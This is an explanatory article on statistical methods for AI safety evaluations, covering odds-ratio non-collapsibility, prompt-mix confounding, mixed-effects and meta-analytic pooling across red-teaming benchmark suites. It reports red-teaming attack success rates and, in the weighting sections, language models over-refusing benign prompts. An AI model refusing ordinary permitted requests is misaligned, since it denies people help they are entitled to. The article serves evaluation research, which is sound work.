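*Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) uses a stricter definition, which calls a measure strictly collapsible if it has the same value in every group and in the merged data. Under this definition, the risk difference is collapsible in suites S and T, but the risk ratio isn't, because its value differs between the two suites.

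Greenland and colleagues trace the study of such discrepancies back to a 1903 paper by Udny Yule. They note that people often call the discrepancies Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, although some reserve that name for cases where merging reverses the direction of an effect. Wermuth (1987), in *Parametric Collapsibility and the Lack of Moderating Effects in Contingency Tables*, worked out exactly when merging two groups preserves an odds ratio or a risk ratio that they share. Her results imply that if both versions of a model answer the same prompts, merging never changes a shared risk ratio, but it does change a shared odds ratio if the version and the suite both affect the outcome.

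Neuhaus and Jewell extended the analysis to regression models in *A Geometric Approach to Assess Bias Due to Omitted Covariates* (*Biometrika*, 1993). They showed that leaving out a variable related to the outcome can change the estimated effect of a treatment even in a randomised trial, where the variable is unrelated to who gets the treatment.

### Non-collapsibility, confounding and effects that differ

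A merged odds ratio can differ from the values in the groups for three reasons, and analysts often confuse them.

Non-collapsibility is a mathematical property of the odds ratio. It occurs even if both systems answer the same prompts and the odds ratio is the same in every group.

Prompt mix confounds the comparison if one system answered a larger share of hard prompts than the other. Part of the difference between their merged rates then comes from the prompts, which distorts the risk difference and the risk ratio as well as the odds ratio.

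The effect may also truly differ between groups, which epidemiologists call effect modification. For example, an update might work well on English prompts and badly on Zulu ones. Whether the effect differs between groups depends on the measure, as the first section showed.

The change from 1/9 to 9/49 is entirely due to non-collapsibility, because both versions answered the same prompts and the odds ratio was the same in each suite.

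The direction of the change can help distinguish non-collapsibility from confounding. When both systems have the same mix of groups and the odds ratio is the same in every group, non-collapsibility can only move the merged odds ratio towards 1. Wermuth also shows that when the mix is the same, a system that does better in every group must do better in the merged data. If merging reverses such a result, the systems must have faced different mixes of prompts.

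Epidemiologists often look for confounding by checking whether an estimate changes when they adjust for another variable. Whitcomb and Naimi explain that this check is unreliable for odds ratios, because non-collapsibility can change the estimate even when there is no confounding. The check can also miss real confounding. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, a treatment has an odds ratio of 2.67 in both halves of a population and 2.25 in the whole population. If the comparison group has too many low-risk people, confounding cancels out the effect of non-collapsibility, and the merged odds ratio becomes 2.67, the same as in each half.

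### Treating each prompt as a group

Prompts within a single suite also differ in how easily they produce an unsafe response, so an odds ratio for the whole suite already merges groups of prompts.

In the paired table for suite S, dividing the 5 broken prompts by the 405 fixed ones gave an odds ratio of 0.012, against 0.11 from the totals. This calculation uses only the prompts whose outcome changed, which may seem an odd way to estimate an effect. To see why it works, suppose that a particular prompt has odds of o before the update and r × o after it, where r is the same for every prompt. If the two responses are independent given the prompt, the probabilities of the two kinds of change are

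P(broken) = [r × o / (1 + r × o)] × [1 / (1 + o)]

P(fixed) = [1 / (1 + r × o)] × [o / (1 + o)]

The probability of breaking divided by the probability of fixing is r for any value of o. We can therefore estimate r from the ratio of broken to fixed prompts without knowing how vulnerable each prompt was.

An odds ratio of 0.012 means the odds of an unsafe response fall 81-fold on each prompt. A prompt with a 50% chance of an unsafe response before the update has a 1.2% chance after it, while a prompt with a 99% chance still has a 55% chance. The odds for the whole suite can therefore fall only ninefold, because most of the remaining failures come from prompts that were extremely vulnerable before the update.

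This estimate is less certain than the one from the totals because it depends on only five broken prompts. Its usual 95% interval is about 0.005 to 0.030. The estimate also assumes that each prompt has some chance of either outcome. If the model always gave the same response to a prompt, the odds for that prompt would be zero or infinite, and 5/405 would be only a ratio of two counts.

### Mixed-effects logistic regression

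Evaluators who have several responses per prompt, or several factors to study, often use mixed-effects logistic regression. For two versions of a model, its simplest form is

log-odds for prompt i = α + β × version + uᵢ

Here version is 0 for the old model and 1 for the updated one. The random intercept uᵢ measures how much more or less vulnerable prompt i is than a typical prompt. The analyst usually assumes that the uᵢ are normally distributed with mean zero and estimates their variance, σ². Because the regression includes uᵢ, β is the change in log-odds on the same prompt, and e^β is a conditional odds ratio.

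To find the marginal odds ratio, the analyst averages the predicted rates over the distribution of uᵢ and calculates the odds from the averages. A common shortcut gives a good approximation:

marginal log OR ≈ β / √(1 + 0.346 × σ²)

The constant 0.346 comes from approximating the logistic curve with the curve of a normal distribution. The more prompts vary, the closer the marginal odds ratio is to 1. If an update multiplied the odds by 1/9 on every prompt, as the logit adjustment in an earlier section could, the odds ratio for the whole suite would be about 0.15 with a standard deviation of 1 for uᵢ, 0.24 with a standard deviation of 2 and 0.34 with a standard deviation of 3.

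In suite S, the conditional log odds ratio (−4.39) is exactly twice the marginal one (−2.20). The formula gives this result when the variance is 8.7, which is a standard deviation of about 2.9. Prompts one standard deviation above and below the typical prompt would then have had failure rates of 95% and 5% before the update, so a gap this large requires a very wide spread of prompts.

*Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) points out that shortcuts of this kind, from papers in 1988 and 1991, are only approximate. It also cites a 2003 paper in which Wang and Louis found a distribution for uᵢ that makes the shrinkage exact.

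*Marginal versus Random-effects Models*, a textbook chapter, compares marginal and conditional estimates from repeated measurements of toenail infections. The conditional coefficients were 2.2 to 2.9 times the marginal ones. The random intercept had a standard deviation of 4.02, for which the formula gives a ratio of about 2.6.

### A red-teaming study with large odds ratios

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, used mixed-effects logistic regression to compare four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral's Pixtral 12B. A team of 26 people wrote 726 prompts meant to elicit harmful responses. Half combined text with an image, and half were text-only equivalents. The researchers sent every prompt to all four models, and 17 annotators rated how harmful the responses were. The regression had random intercepts for prompt (variance 3.67) and annotator (variance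 0.43).

The text of the paper gives a coefficient of 4.27 for Pixtral relative to GPT-4o, which is a conditional odds ratio of about 72. With a total variance of 4.10, the formula divides the coefficient by 1.56, leaving a marginal odds ratio of about 16. However, two tables in the paper give the coefficient as 4.67, which appears to be correct because the model's separate estimates for Pixtral and GPT-4o also differ by 4.67. This coefficient corresponds to a conditional odds ratio of about 107 and a marginal one of about 20.

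The regression lets the gap between models vary by prompt type and uses multimodal prompts as the reference category, so the coefficient compares Pixtral with GPT-4o on multimodal prompts only. Their raw attack success rates on these prompts were 61% and 8%, which gives an odds ratio of 18, close to the 20 from the formula. On all prompts, the rates were 62% and 19%, which gives an odds ratio of only 7.

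The overall odds ratio of 7 is lower largely because the effect truly differs between the two types of prompt. On text-only prompts, GPT-4o failed 30% of the time and Pixtral 64%, an odds ratio of about 4. Prompt mix doesn't confound the comparison, because every model received the same prompts. The drop from 107 to 18 is therefore mostly due to non-collapsibility, while the drop from 18 to 7 comes from adding text-only prompts, on which the two models were closer together.

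The paper also reports "estimated marginal means", which it converts into probabilities. Despite the name, these are conditional on a typical prompt and a typical annotator, with both random intercepts set to zero. The next table compares them with the raw rates and with the rates obtained by dividing each estimated log-odds by 1.56.

| Model and type of prompt | Typical prompt | After applying the formula | Raw rate |
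|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, multimodal | 2.1% | 7.8% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, text-only | 19.1% | 28.4% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multimodal | 1.6% | 6.6% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text-only | 4.9% | 13.0% | 14% |
| Pixtral 12B, multimodal | 69.7% | 63.0% | 61% |
| Pixtral 12B, text-only | 73.3% | 65.7% | 64% |
| Qwen VL Plus, multimodal | 42.5% | 45.2% | 45% |
| Qwen VL Plus, text-only | 21.3% | 30.2% | 32% |

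The formula brings all eight estimates to within about two percentage points of the raw rates. Someone who read 2.1% as GPT-4o's failure rate on multimodal prompts would underestimate it by a factor of nearly four. A typical prompt rarely caused a failure, but a minority of prompts did so much more often and account for most of the failures.

The precision of the coefficient is more doubtful. The paper reports a standard error of 0.07, but an 8% failure rate on 363 multimodal prompts is only about 29 harmful responses, which alone would suggest a standard error of around 0.2. The reported figure is probably smaller because the regression counts each annotator's rating as a separate observation. It has no term for the individual response, so it treats several ratings of one harmful response almost as if each were of a different response.

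### Estimating the marginal odds ratio directly

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) are the main alternative to mixed-effects models for repeated responses. They leave out the random intercept and model the average event rate for each version. The analyst still has to allow for correlation between responses to the same prompt, but this affects the estimate's precision, not the coefficient's meaning. For suite S, GEE with version as the only explanatory variable gives the marginal odds ratio of 1/9.

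GEE coefficients can still be conditional on other variables in the model. If the analyst fits GEE to the merged data from S and T with version as the only predictor, the odds ratio is 9/49. Adding a variable for the suite changes it to 1/9, which is conditional on the suite but marginal over the prompts within it.

Heagerty and Zeger (2000), in *Marginalized Multilevel Models and Likelihood Inference*, explain that two analysts who use the same model for the average rates are estimating the same quantity even if they make different assumptions about correlation. In mixed-effects models, by contrast, the coefficients depend on what the analyst assumes about the random effects. In one of their examples, on rat pup survival, variation between litters depended on whether the mother had received a toxic substance. Allowing for this greatly changed the conditional estimate of the substance's effect.

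A safety update could cause the same problem. If it gives complete protection on some prompts and none on others, it changes both the average rate and how much the rate varies across prompts, so a statistical model with a single variance for both versions would be wrong.

Standard GEE doesn't specify a full probability model, so analysts can't use it for likelihood-based tests or to predict how often a particular prompt will fail. They can keep a full probability model and still get a marginal odds ratio by using the model Heagerty and Zeger propose, which keeps the random effects but has coefficients that describe the average rates.

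Analysts can also calculate a marginal odds ratio from an ordinary logistic regression using G-computation, which Jann and Karlson (2022) describe in *Marginal odds ratios*. The analyst fits the regression, predicts every observation's probability under each condition, and averages the predictions for each condition. The analyst can then use the two averages to calculate an odds ratio, a risk difference, or a risk ratio.

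Their example uses data on 6,809 young people to compare how often men and women were in science and technology training. The odds ratio was 1.94 without adjustment and 1.96 in a regression that also included maths scores, whether the person had repeated a grade, and the number of books at home. The marginal odds ratio from the same regression was 1.68, so adjusting for these factors did reduce the gap between men and women. The 1.96 doesn't show this reduction because conditioning on the factors also moved the odds ratio away from 1 by about the same amount.

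### Whether the conditional odds ratio is biased

Neuhaus and Jewell describe the change in a coefficient when an analyst leaves out a variable as bias. The word is still common, but it implies that either the marginal or the conditional odds ratio must be wrong. Greenland and colleagues argue, however, that a marginal odds ratio is unbiased as long as nobody reads it as the effect within a group or on an individual. Whitcomb and Naimi likewise consider the conditional odds ratio a valid answer to a question about people with the same value of the other variable. Jann and Karlson describe the two as different estimands.

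Both odds ratios for suite S are correct, the conditional one of 0.012 for a given prompt and the pooled one of 0.11 for the suite as a whole. A researcher testing whether an update shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt needs the conditional odds ratio, because even a constant shift would look smaller in the totals. A developer who wants to know how many attacks will succeed can't work that out from the conditional odds ratio without also knowing the distribution of baseline rates across prompts.

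The conditional odds ratio is harder to compare between studies. Jann and Karlson note that a given population has only one marginal odds ratio but a different conditional one for each set of variables in the model. Suppose one team analyses the merged data from S and T with a variable for the suite and reports an odds ratio of 0.11, while another leaves the variable out and reports 0.18. Both have analysed the same 4,000 responses correctly, but readers might think that the teams disagree about the update or that one of them made a mistake.

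## Pooling results from different benchmarks

Safety reports often combine results from several suites into one number. That number depends on which prompts each system answered, how much weight each suite gets, and whether the analyst averages event rates or effects. The analyst should settle these points in that order, because the formulas for combining suites only make sense once the first two are clear.

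### Checking that both systems faced the same mix

In the previous section's merged benchmark, both versions of the model answered 1,000 prompts from suite S and 1,000 from suite T. Suppose instead that the old model answered 1,800 prompts like those in S and 200 like those in T, while the updated model answered 200 like those in S and 1,800 like those in T.

| | S-type prompts | T-type prompts | Merged |
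|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 900 of 1,800 (50%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 1,080 of 2,000 (54%) |
| Updated model | 20 of 200 (10%) | 900 of 1,800 (50%) | 920 of 2,000 (46%) |
| RD (points) | −40 | −40 | −8 |

The update lowers the success rate by 40 points on both types of prompt, but the merged counts show a fall of only 8 points because the updated model answered far more of the hard prompts. This confounding by prompt mix affects every measure. The merged risk ratio is 0.85 and the merged odds ratio is 0.73.

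A slightly weaker update would appear harmful. If the update had cut the rate on T-type prompts from 90% to 60%, the merged rate would have risen from 54% to 55%, even though attacks would have succeeded less often on both types.

This can easily happen when a developer adds harder attacks to its tests between releases and then compares the new model's overall rate with the one in the old model's report. A milder version happens when two runs start with the same prompts but the analyst drops responses that timed out or that the judge couldn't classify. If one system loses more hard prompts than the other, the mixes of scored prompts no longer match. An analyst can detect both problems by counting the scored prompts by suite and by system, but can't tell from those counts whether one system lost the harder prompts within a suite.

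The best remedy is to run both systems on the same prompts. If the old model is no longer available, the analyst can standardise the rates. For each system, this means calculating

standardised rate = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are now the system's event rates in each suite, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1 and are the same for both systems. With half the weight on each type of prompt, the rates in the table become 70% and 30%, and the risk difference is −40 points again. If one of the systems never answered any prompts of a given type, the analyst has to leave that type out or assume something about the missing rate, such as a constant odds ratio.

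In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used this calculation to compare demographic groups. They tested 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks to see whether the models refuse more often when a prompt mentions a particular group. Some groups appear more often in toxic prompts, which models refuse more often regardless of the group mentioned. Suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 10% of benign ones. If 80% of the prompts mentioning a group are toxic, that group's refusal rate will be 74%. If the benchmark as a whole has equal numbers of toxic and benign prompts, the group's standardised rate will be 50%.

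In the real data, the adjustment changed much less. The largest gaps between raw and adjusted refusal rates were 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. The adjustment accounts only for the split between toxic and benign prompts, so toxic prompts about one group could still be harder to recognise than those about another. The audit's comparisons between models don't need this adjustment, because every model ran on the same benchmarks.

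### Choosing the weights

A pooled number applies to one particular mix of benchmarks, even when both systems answered the same prompts. To show how much the mix can matter, the developer now adds suite U, which has 820 prompts. Attacks on U rarely worked even before the update, which reduced the number of successes from 82 to 10. The success rate falls from 10% to 1.2%, a risk difference of −8.8 points and a risk ratio of 0.12. The odds ratio is 1/9, as in the other two suites.

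The next table standardises the results from S, T and U with three sets of weights. The last set assumes that 90% of harmful requests from real users will resemble those in U, 8% those in S, and 2% those in T.

| Weights | Rate before | Rate after | RD (points) | RR | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt equal | 52.6% | 21.6% | −30.9 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Every suite equal | 50.0% | 20.4% | −29.6 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
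| Expected use (90% U, 8% S, 2% T) | 14.8% | 2.9% | −11.9 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Weighting every prompt equally describes what happened on these 2,820 prompts. It gives the same answer as merging the counts, and large suites have more influence. That can be hard to justify, since the size of a suite often reflects how easy its prompts were to write or generate. Weighting every suite equally makes more sense if each suite covers a different kind of harm and the developer considers those harms equally important. In this example the two weightings give similar results because the suites are close in size.

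Expected-use weights are the right choice for predicting how many unsafe responses users will receive. Software engineers call such a set of weights an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs that a program receives in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes such profiles in a statistical model of language-model reliability, defined as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. With the expected-use weights above, the chance of handling ten harmful requests without an unsafe response would rise from 20% to 75%.

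An operational profile describes typical users, though, not attackers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish reliability from security, which must account for deliberate attempts to cause failures. An attacker who can choose between the methods in the three suites will choose those in T, which still work half the time after the update. For that threat, the rate on the worst suite is more informative than any average.

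The choice of weights can also change which of two models looks better. In Al Hasan and Biswas's results, Falcon3-7B refused 8.0% of benign prompts in the hate-speech benchmark ToxiGen, against 17.1% for Llama-3-8B. On XSTest, which uses harmless questions that sound dangerous, Falcon refused 8.9% and Llama 4.2%. Averaged over all four benchmarks with equal weights, Falcon has the lower over-refusal rate, at 7.2% against 8.8%. If XSTest received more than about 44% of the weight and the other three shared the rest equally, Llama would have the lower rate. (The XSTest rates are also the least certain of the four, with margins of 3.5 points for Falcon and 2.5 for Llama.)

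When suites are weighted equally, a small suite can be the main source of uncertainty. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives an example with two models and three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. The models score the same on the two large tasks, but model B answers 15 more questions correctly on the smallest one. With tasks weighted equally, B leads by 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval for its lead runs from −1.0 to +5.9 points. With questions weighted equally, B would lead by only 0.05 points.

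In this simulation, B is better on the small task by 2.5 points, so its true average lead with equal task weights is 0.8 points. Longjohn and colleagues show that a Bayesian analysis can detect this lead, with an interval of −2.1 to −0.3. But they used priors centred on about 52.5% for B and 50% for A on every task, with as much weight as 4,000 earlier answers per task. The interval is therefore narrower largely because of prior information that favoured B, and a tester without such information couldn't expect the same result.

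### Finding prompts that appear in several suites

Some suites include prompts taken from others, so a merged benchmark can contain the same prompt twice. If two suites of 1,000 prompts share 200, merging them gives 2,000 rows but only 1,800 different prompts. If attacks succeed on 90% of the shared prompts and 40% of the others, the success rate is 50% across all rows but 45.6% when each prompt is counted once.

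Duplicates also make the results look more precise than they are. The variance of a weighted average over suites, as Longjohn and colleagues write it, is

Var(Σ wⱼYⱼ) = Σ wⱼ² × Var(Yⱼ) + 2 × Σ wⱼwₖ × Cov(Yⱼ, Yₖ)

where Yⱼ is the result on suite j and the last sum runs over all pairs of suites. Most analyses assume that suites are independent and leave out the covariance term. Shared prompts make the covariance positive, because a model that fails on a prompt in one suite will probably fail on it in the other. In the example with 200 shared prompts, if each gets the same result both times and prompts are otherwise equally variable, the true variance is 20% higher than the usual formula gives, and the standard error is about 10% higher.

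If the analyst weights prompts equally, they can keep one copy of each. If they weight suites equally, they can reasonably leave a shared prompt in both suites when it belongs to the subject of both. The standard error must then come from a method that treats the two copies as one prompt, such as resampling whole prompts. Searching for identical text will miss paraphrases, which the text-similarity grouping of Llewellyn and colleagues could help find. If the suites use different judges, the analyst should also rescore the shared prompts with a single judge.

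### Comparing the methods

Analysts can combine the three suites in several ways. In the formulas below, *a* and *b* are the numbers of successful attacks and safe responses in a suite after the update, and *c* and *d* are the same counts before it. *N* is the sum of all four, and Σ means the sum over suites.

Merging the counts gives

OR = (Σa × Σd) / (Σb × Σc)

which is 0.25 for S, T and U. It describes the whole collection of prompts, and it is confounded if the two systems faced different mixes.

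In 1959, the statisticians Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published a method that compares the two conditions within each group before adding up. Their estimate of a shared odds ratio is

OR = Σ(a × d / N) / Σ(b × c / N)

The two terms are 25 and 225 for S and T each, and 4.5 and 40.5 for U. The result is 54.5/490.5, or 1/9. In the example with unequal prompt mixes, the Mantel–Haenszel method also gives an odds ratio of 1/9 and a risk difference of −40 points, so it removes that confounding.

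The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is conditional on the groups the analyst chooses. If each prompt in suite S is its own group, the formula gives 0.012, the same value as the paired table.

Logistic regression with suite terms makes the same kind of comparison with a model:

log-odds = α for the suite + β × version

Each suite has its own baseline, α, and all suites share the effect β. For these data e^β is 1/9. An interaction between version and suite would let the effect differ between suites.

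Meta-analysis starts from a separate estimate for each suite. If yᵢ is the estimate for suite i, such as its log odds ratio, and sᵢ is its standard error, the pooled effect is

Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

A random-effects analysis assumes that true effects vary between suites and estimates their variance, τ², from the data. A common-effect analysis assumes that every suite has the same true effect, so it sets τ² to zero.

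| Method | RD (points) | RR | OR | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged counts | −30.9 | 0.41 | 0.25 | The change over these 2,820 prompts |
| Standardised, equal suites | −29.6 | 0.41 | 0.26 | The change in an equal mix of the three suites |
| Simple average of the suites' effects | −29.6 | 0.29 | 0.11 | The average of three separate effects |
| Mantel–Haenszel | −30.9 | 0.41 | 0.11 | One effect shared by all suites |
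| Logistic regression with suite terms | – | – | 0.11 | One odds ratio shared by all suites |
| Common-effect meta-analysis | −22.0 | 0.50 | 0.11 | One effect shared by all suites |
| Random-effects meta-analysis | −29.6 | 0.25 | 0.11 | The average effect in a wider population of suites |

The meta-analyses in this table treat the two versions' runs as separate samples, and the random-effects rows use a common method called DerSimonian–Laird.

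Every method that compares versions within suites gives an odds ratio of 0.11, because each suite has that odds ratio. This agreement is a feature of the invented data. The risk ratios differ between suites, so the pooled risk ratio ranges from 0.25 to 0.50 depending on the method. A developer could describe the same update as cutting successful attacks by 50%, 59%, 71% or 75%.

Only the 59% figure describes the fall in the number of successful attacks, from 1,482 to 610. The simple average of the three risk ratios implies a larger reduction because it weights U and T equally. The update removed 88% of successes on U and 44% on T, but U had only 82 successes before the update, while T had 900.

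Common-effect meta-analysis errs in the other direction. It weights each suite by the precision of its estimate, which depends on the effect measure. Risk ratios are very precise when events are common, so T gets 89% of the weight. Risk differences are precise when events are rare, so U gets 58% of the weight, compared with only 6% for the log odds ratio. These weights give the most precise estimate if every suite has the same effect, but otherwise they average the effects in proportions that nobody chose.

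Mantel–Haenszel weights cause the same difficulty to a lesser degree. The Mantel–Haenszel risk difference and risk ratio match those from the merged counts here, but only because both versions answered equally many prompts in every suite. A suite's weight in the risk difference is n₁ × n₀ / (n₁ + n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of prompts the two versions answered in that suite. If the updated model had answered only 82 of the prompts in U, that suite's weight would fall from 410 to 75, for reasons unrelated to its importance.

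Random-effects meta-analysis estimates how well the update would work on average across suites like these. It gives a risk ratio of 0.25 with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.59, which is probably still too narrow because there are only three suites. The merged risk ratio of 0.41 has a much narrower interval, about 0.39 to 0.44. With thousands of prompts, a developer can know precisely what happened on three suites and still be very uncertain about the result on a fourth.

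Standardisation lets the analyst choose the weights openly and then report any measure. The other methods that compare versions within suites are more useful for testing whether an effect is constant, or for estimating it precisely when there is good evidence that it is.

### When some suites are more varied than others

Each suite's odds ratio remains valid after pooling, since it compares both versions on that suite's own prompts. But because of non-collapsibility, it is closer to 1 in suites whose prompts vary more. Two suites can therefore have different odds ratios even if the update multiplies the odds by the same factor on every prompt.

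A mixed suite of 1,000 prompts, half from S and half from T, has an odds ratio of 0.18, like the merged benchmark in the previous section. Averaging the log odds ratios of S, T and the mixed suite gives a pooled odds ratio of 0.13, which is hard to interpret because it is neither the odds ratio within S and within T (0.11) nor the odds ratio for all the prompts together (0.18).

A test for differences between suites would mislead the developer here. If the developer treats the runs as separate samples, the difference between 0.11 and 0.18 has a p-value of about 0.001. The developer might then look for a reason the update works less well on the mixed suite, although the risk difference is −40 points in all three suites.

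In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Harlan Campbell and Jeroen Jansen describe the same problem in medicine. Researchers who combine trials usually assume that if a treatment works equally well in every kind of patient, all the trials estimate the same odds ratio, even if their baseline risks differ. Non-collapsibility makes that assumption false when some trials enrol a more varied mix of patients than others.

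Their example has three trials of equal size that test a treatment for lung disease. The first enrols only smokers, who have a 50% risk of the disease without the treatment. The second enrols only non-smokers, who have a 12% risk. The third enrols equal numbers of both. The treatment has a log odds ratio of −0.5 (an odds ratio of 0.61) in both smokers and non-smokers, but in the mixed trial the log odds ratio is about −0.425, or 15% closer to zero. A simple average over the three trials gives −0.475 instead of −0.5.

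Campbell and Jansen then simulated one set of results with 1,000 people in each arm of each trial. The standard model, which assumes that all three trials share one odds ratio, gave an estimate of −0.458, with a 95% interval of −0.58 to −0.34.

A random-effects average is still too close to zero. The model allows the trials to have different true effects but assumes that those effects scatter around the value of interest, whereas mixed trials always have weaker odds ratios than unmixed trials with the same underlying effect. Part of the bias also ends up in τ², where it looks like real variation in how well the treatment works. Letting the effect depend on baseline risk doesn't help either, at least in this example. The trials with the highest and lowest baseline risks have the same odds ratio and the trial between them has a weaker one, so a straight line can't fit all three.

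Their own solution is the "bookend" model. The analyst first estimates the baseline risk in every trial, then picks out the trials with the lowest and highest risks and treats each as consisting of a single type of patient. The model describes every other trial as a mixture of those two types and estimates the proportions:

p_mixed = w × p_low + (1 − w) × p_high

The same w applies with and without the treatment. Because the model mixes probabilities rather than log-odds, it accounts for the weaker odds ratio in a mixed trial. Its estimate on the simulated data was −0.492, with an interval of −0.62 to −0.37.

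That is closer to the true value than −0.458, but both intervals include −0.5, and one simulated data set can't show which method does better on average. The simulated data also satisfied both of the bookend model's assumptions. One is that a single factor with two levels, such as smoking, accounts for all important differences in baseline risk. The other is that each of the two extreme trials contains only one type of patient. Campbell and Jansen acknowledge that these are strong assumptions and suggest using the model to check how sensitive the standard result is.

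The bookend model would overestimate the effect for suites S, T and U. It would use U and T as the bookends and treat S, whose baseline is 50%, as an equal mixture of them. With an odds ratio of 1/9, such a mixture would have a success rate of about 26% after the update, but the actual rate in S is 10%. Estimating a stronger effect would reduce this discrepancy.

Campbell and Jansen suspect that the bias is usually small compared with sampling error. They expect it to be largest when baseline risks differ greatly between types of patient, when some trials are very mixed, and when mixed trials supply much of the evidence. They suggest looking more closely if baselines differ by more than one or two units on the log-odds scale. S and T are 2.2 units apart and U and T are 4.4 apart, so baselines in safety suites could easily differ by more than that.

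They also warn that the problem may be worse in network meta-analysis, which compares treatments that no trial has tested against each other. The equivalent for language models would be comparing two updates through a shared older model. Suppose one team tests update A on suite S and gets an odds ratio of 0.11, while another tests update B on the mixed suite and gets 0.18. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.60 in favour of A, even if the two updates have identical effects on every prompt.

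Medical researchers often have only the totals from each published trial, but evaluators who have the result for each prompt don't have to guess which suites are mixtures. They can group the prompts by topic or type of attack across all suites and compare the versions within those groups, or use several responses per prompt to model how vulnerability varies.

### Hierarchical models across suites

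A hierarchical model estimates all the suites together, using data from every suite to inform the estimate for each one. This partial pooling pulls the estimates for small suites towards the overall average and leaves those for large suites almost unchanged. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting Bayesian models of this kind to AI evaluations.

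Luettgau and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. Weighting every item equally gives an overall score of about 78%. The hierarchical model puts the overall score midway between the two domains, with a wide interval. They say that 78% overestimates performance, but it is the right figure for an item chosen at random from the combined set. The hierarchical model instead estimates average performance across domains, with each domain counting about equally.

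Two domains provide little information about how much domains vary in general, so the priors matter a great deal. In this example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains puts about 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but coding and reasoning are about 1.8 apart.

The hierarchical average is also an average of log-odds, which can be far from the average rate. On the log-odds scale, suites S, T and U average 0 before the update and −2.20 after it. These averages convert to probabilities of 50% and 10%, whereas the average rate, with suites weighted equally, falls from 50% to 20.4%. *Estimation of Group Means in Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2019) draws the same distinction for clinical trials, between the response at the average value of a patient characteristic and the average response in the population. Anyone who converts a log-odds average into a percentage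 should state that it describes a typical suite, because readers will probably take it for the average rate over all suites.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also fit models with random effects. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, they distinguish two estimands. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions from which that set could have been drawn. The estimates are often close, but the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions. Two AI models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

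The NIST report applies mixed-effects models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed-effects models gave generalized-accuracy estimates close to the simple averages, with narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions about the data. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two reasoning tasks, a group of language models scored about 83% on average, but scores varied more from question to question on the task about reading tables than on the one about judging logical arguments. This matters when comparing odds ratios, because a change that shifted the log-odds equally on every question would give an odds ratio closer to 1 on the table task.

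Neither estimand necessarily matches the requests that users send. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that neither HiBayES nor Miller's method for adding error bars defines an operational profile. Generalized accuracy is likewise defined over a population of questions similar to those in the benchmark. To predict failures in use, a tester still has to weight the estimates for each suite.

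Hierarchical models also give an interval for each system, but comparing systems by whether their intervals overlap can mislead. Under the rule that HiBayES recommends, no overlap means that the systems differ, partial overlap is inconclusive, and complete overlap means that they perform equally well. But a system tested on very few prompts can have an interval wide enough to contain almost any other, so complete overlap may only reflect a lack of data. Longjohn and colleagues warn that two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the systems is statistically significant, and recommend calculating an interval for the difference.

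### Fitting on one scale and reporting on another

An analyst who fits a logistic regression to several suites can still report any effect measure by applying G-computation as before, but averaging the predicted rates for each version with the weights of the target mix. If the model is Bayesian, repeating the calculation for each posterior draw gives an interval.

Averaging should come after the odds ratio has been applied to each suite. Jansen, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?*, warn health economists against combining a conditional treatment effect with the average baseline risk of a population. For S, T and U, that would mean applying the odds ratio of 1/9 to the merged baseline of 52.6%, which predicts a rate of 11.0% after the update, or 309 successful attacks, when there were actually 610. Applying the same odds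 ratio to each suite's own baseline and then adding up the predicted successes gives the correct total.

This order also makes the choice of measure less important. Jansen and colleagues note that a decision depends on the expected outcomes under each option in the target population, and that a complete model predicts those outcomes whichever measure it uses internally.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) applied this approach in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 language models. The participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The event in this trial is success on a task.

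Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without, a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The researchers then combined all five tasks in a hierarchical logistic model, with a random effect for each participant's skill and partial pooling across tasks. They used the model to simulate outcomes for each participant and task, and calculated risk ratios from the simulated success rates.

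For the core tasks, the model gave a risk ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). This estimate is above 1, unlike the raw ratio of 0.79, because the model uses results from the individual tasks, and the group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five. The researchers also estimated the effect on a "typical" task by predicting results for new participants on a new task of the same kind, which gave a risk ratio of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

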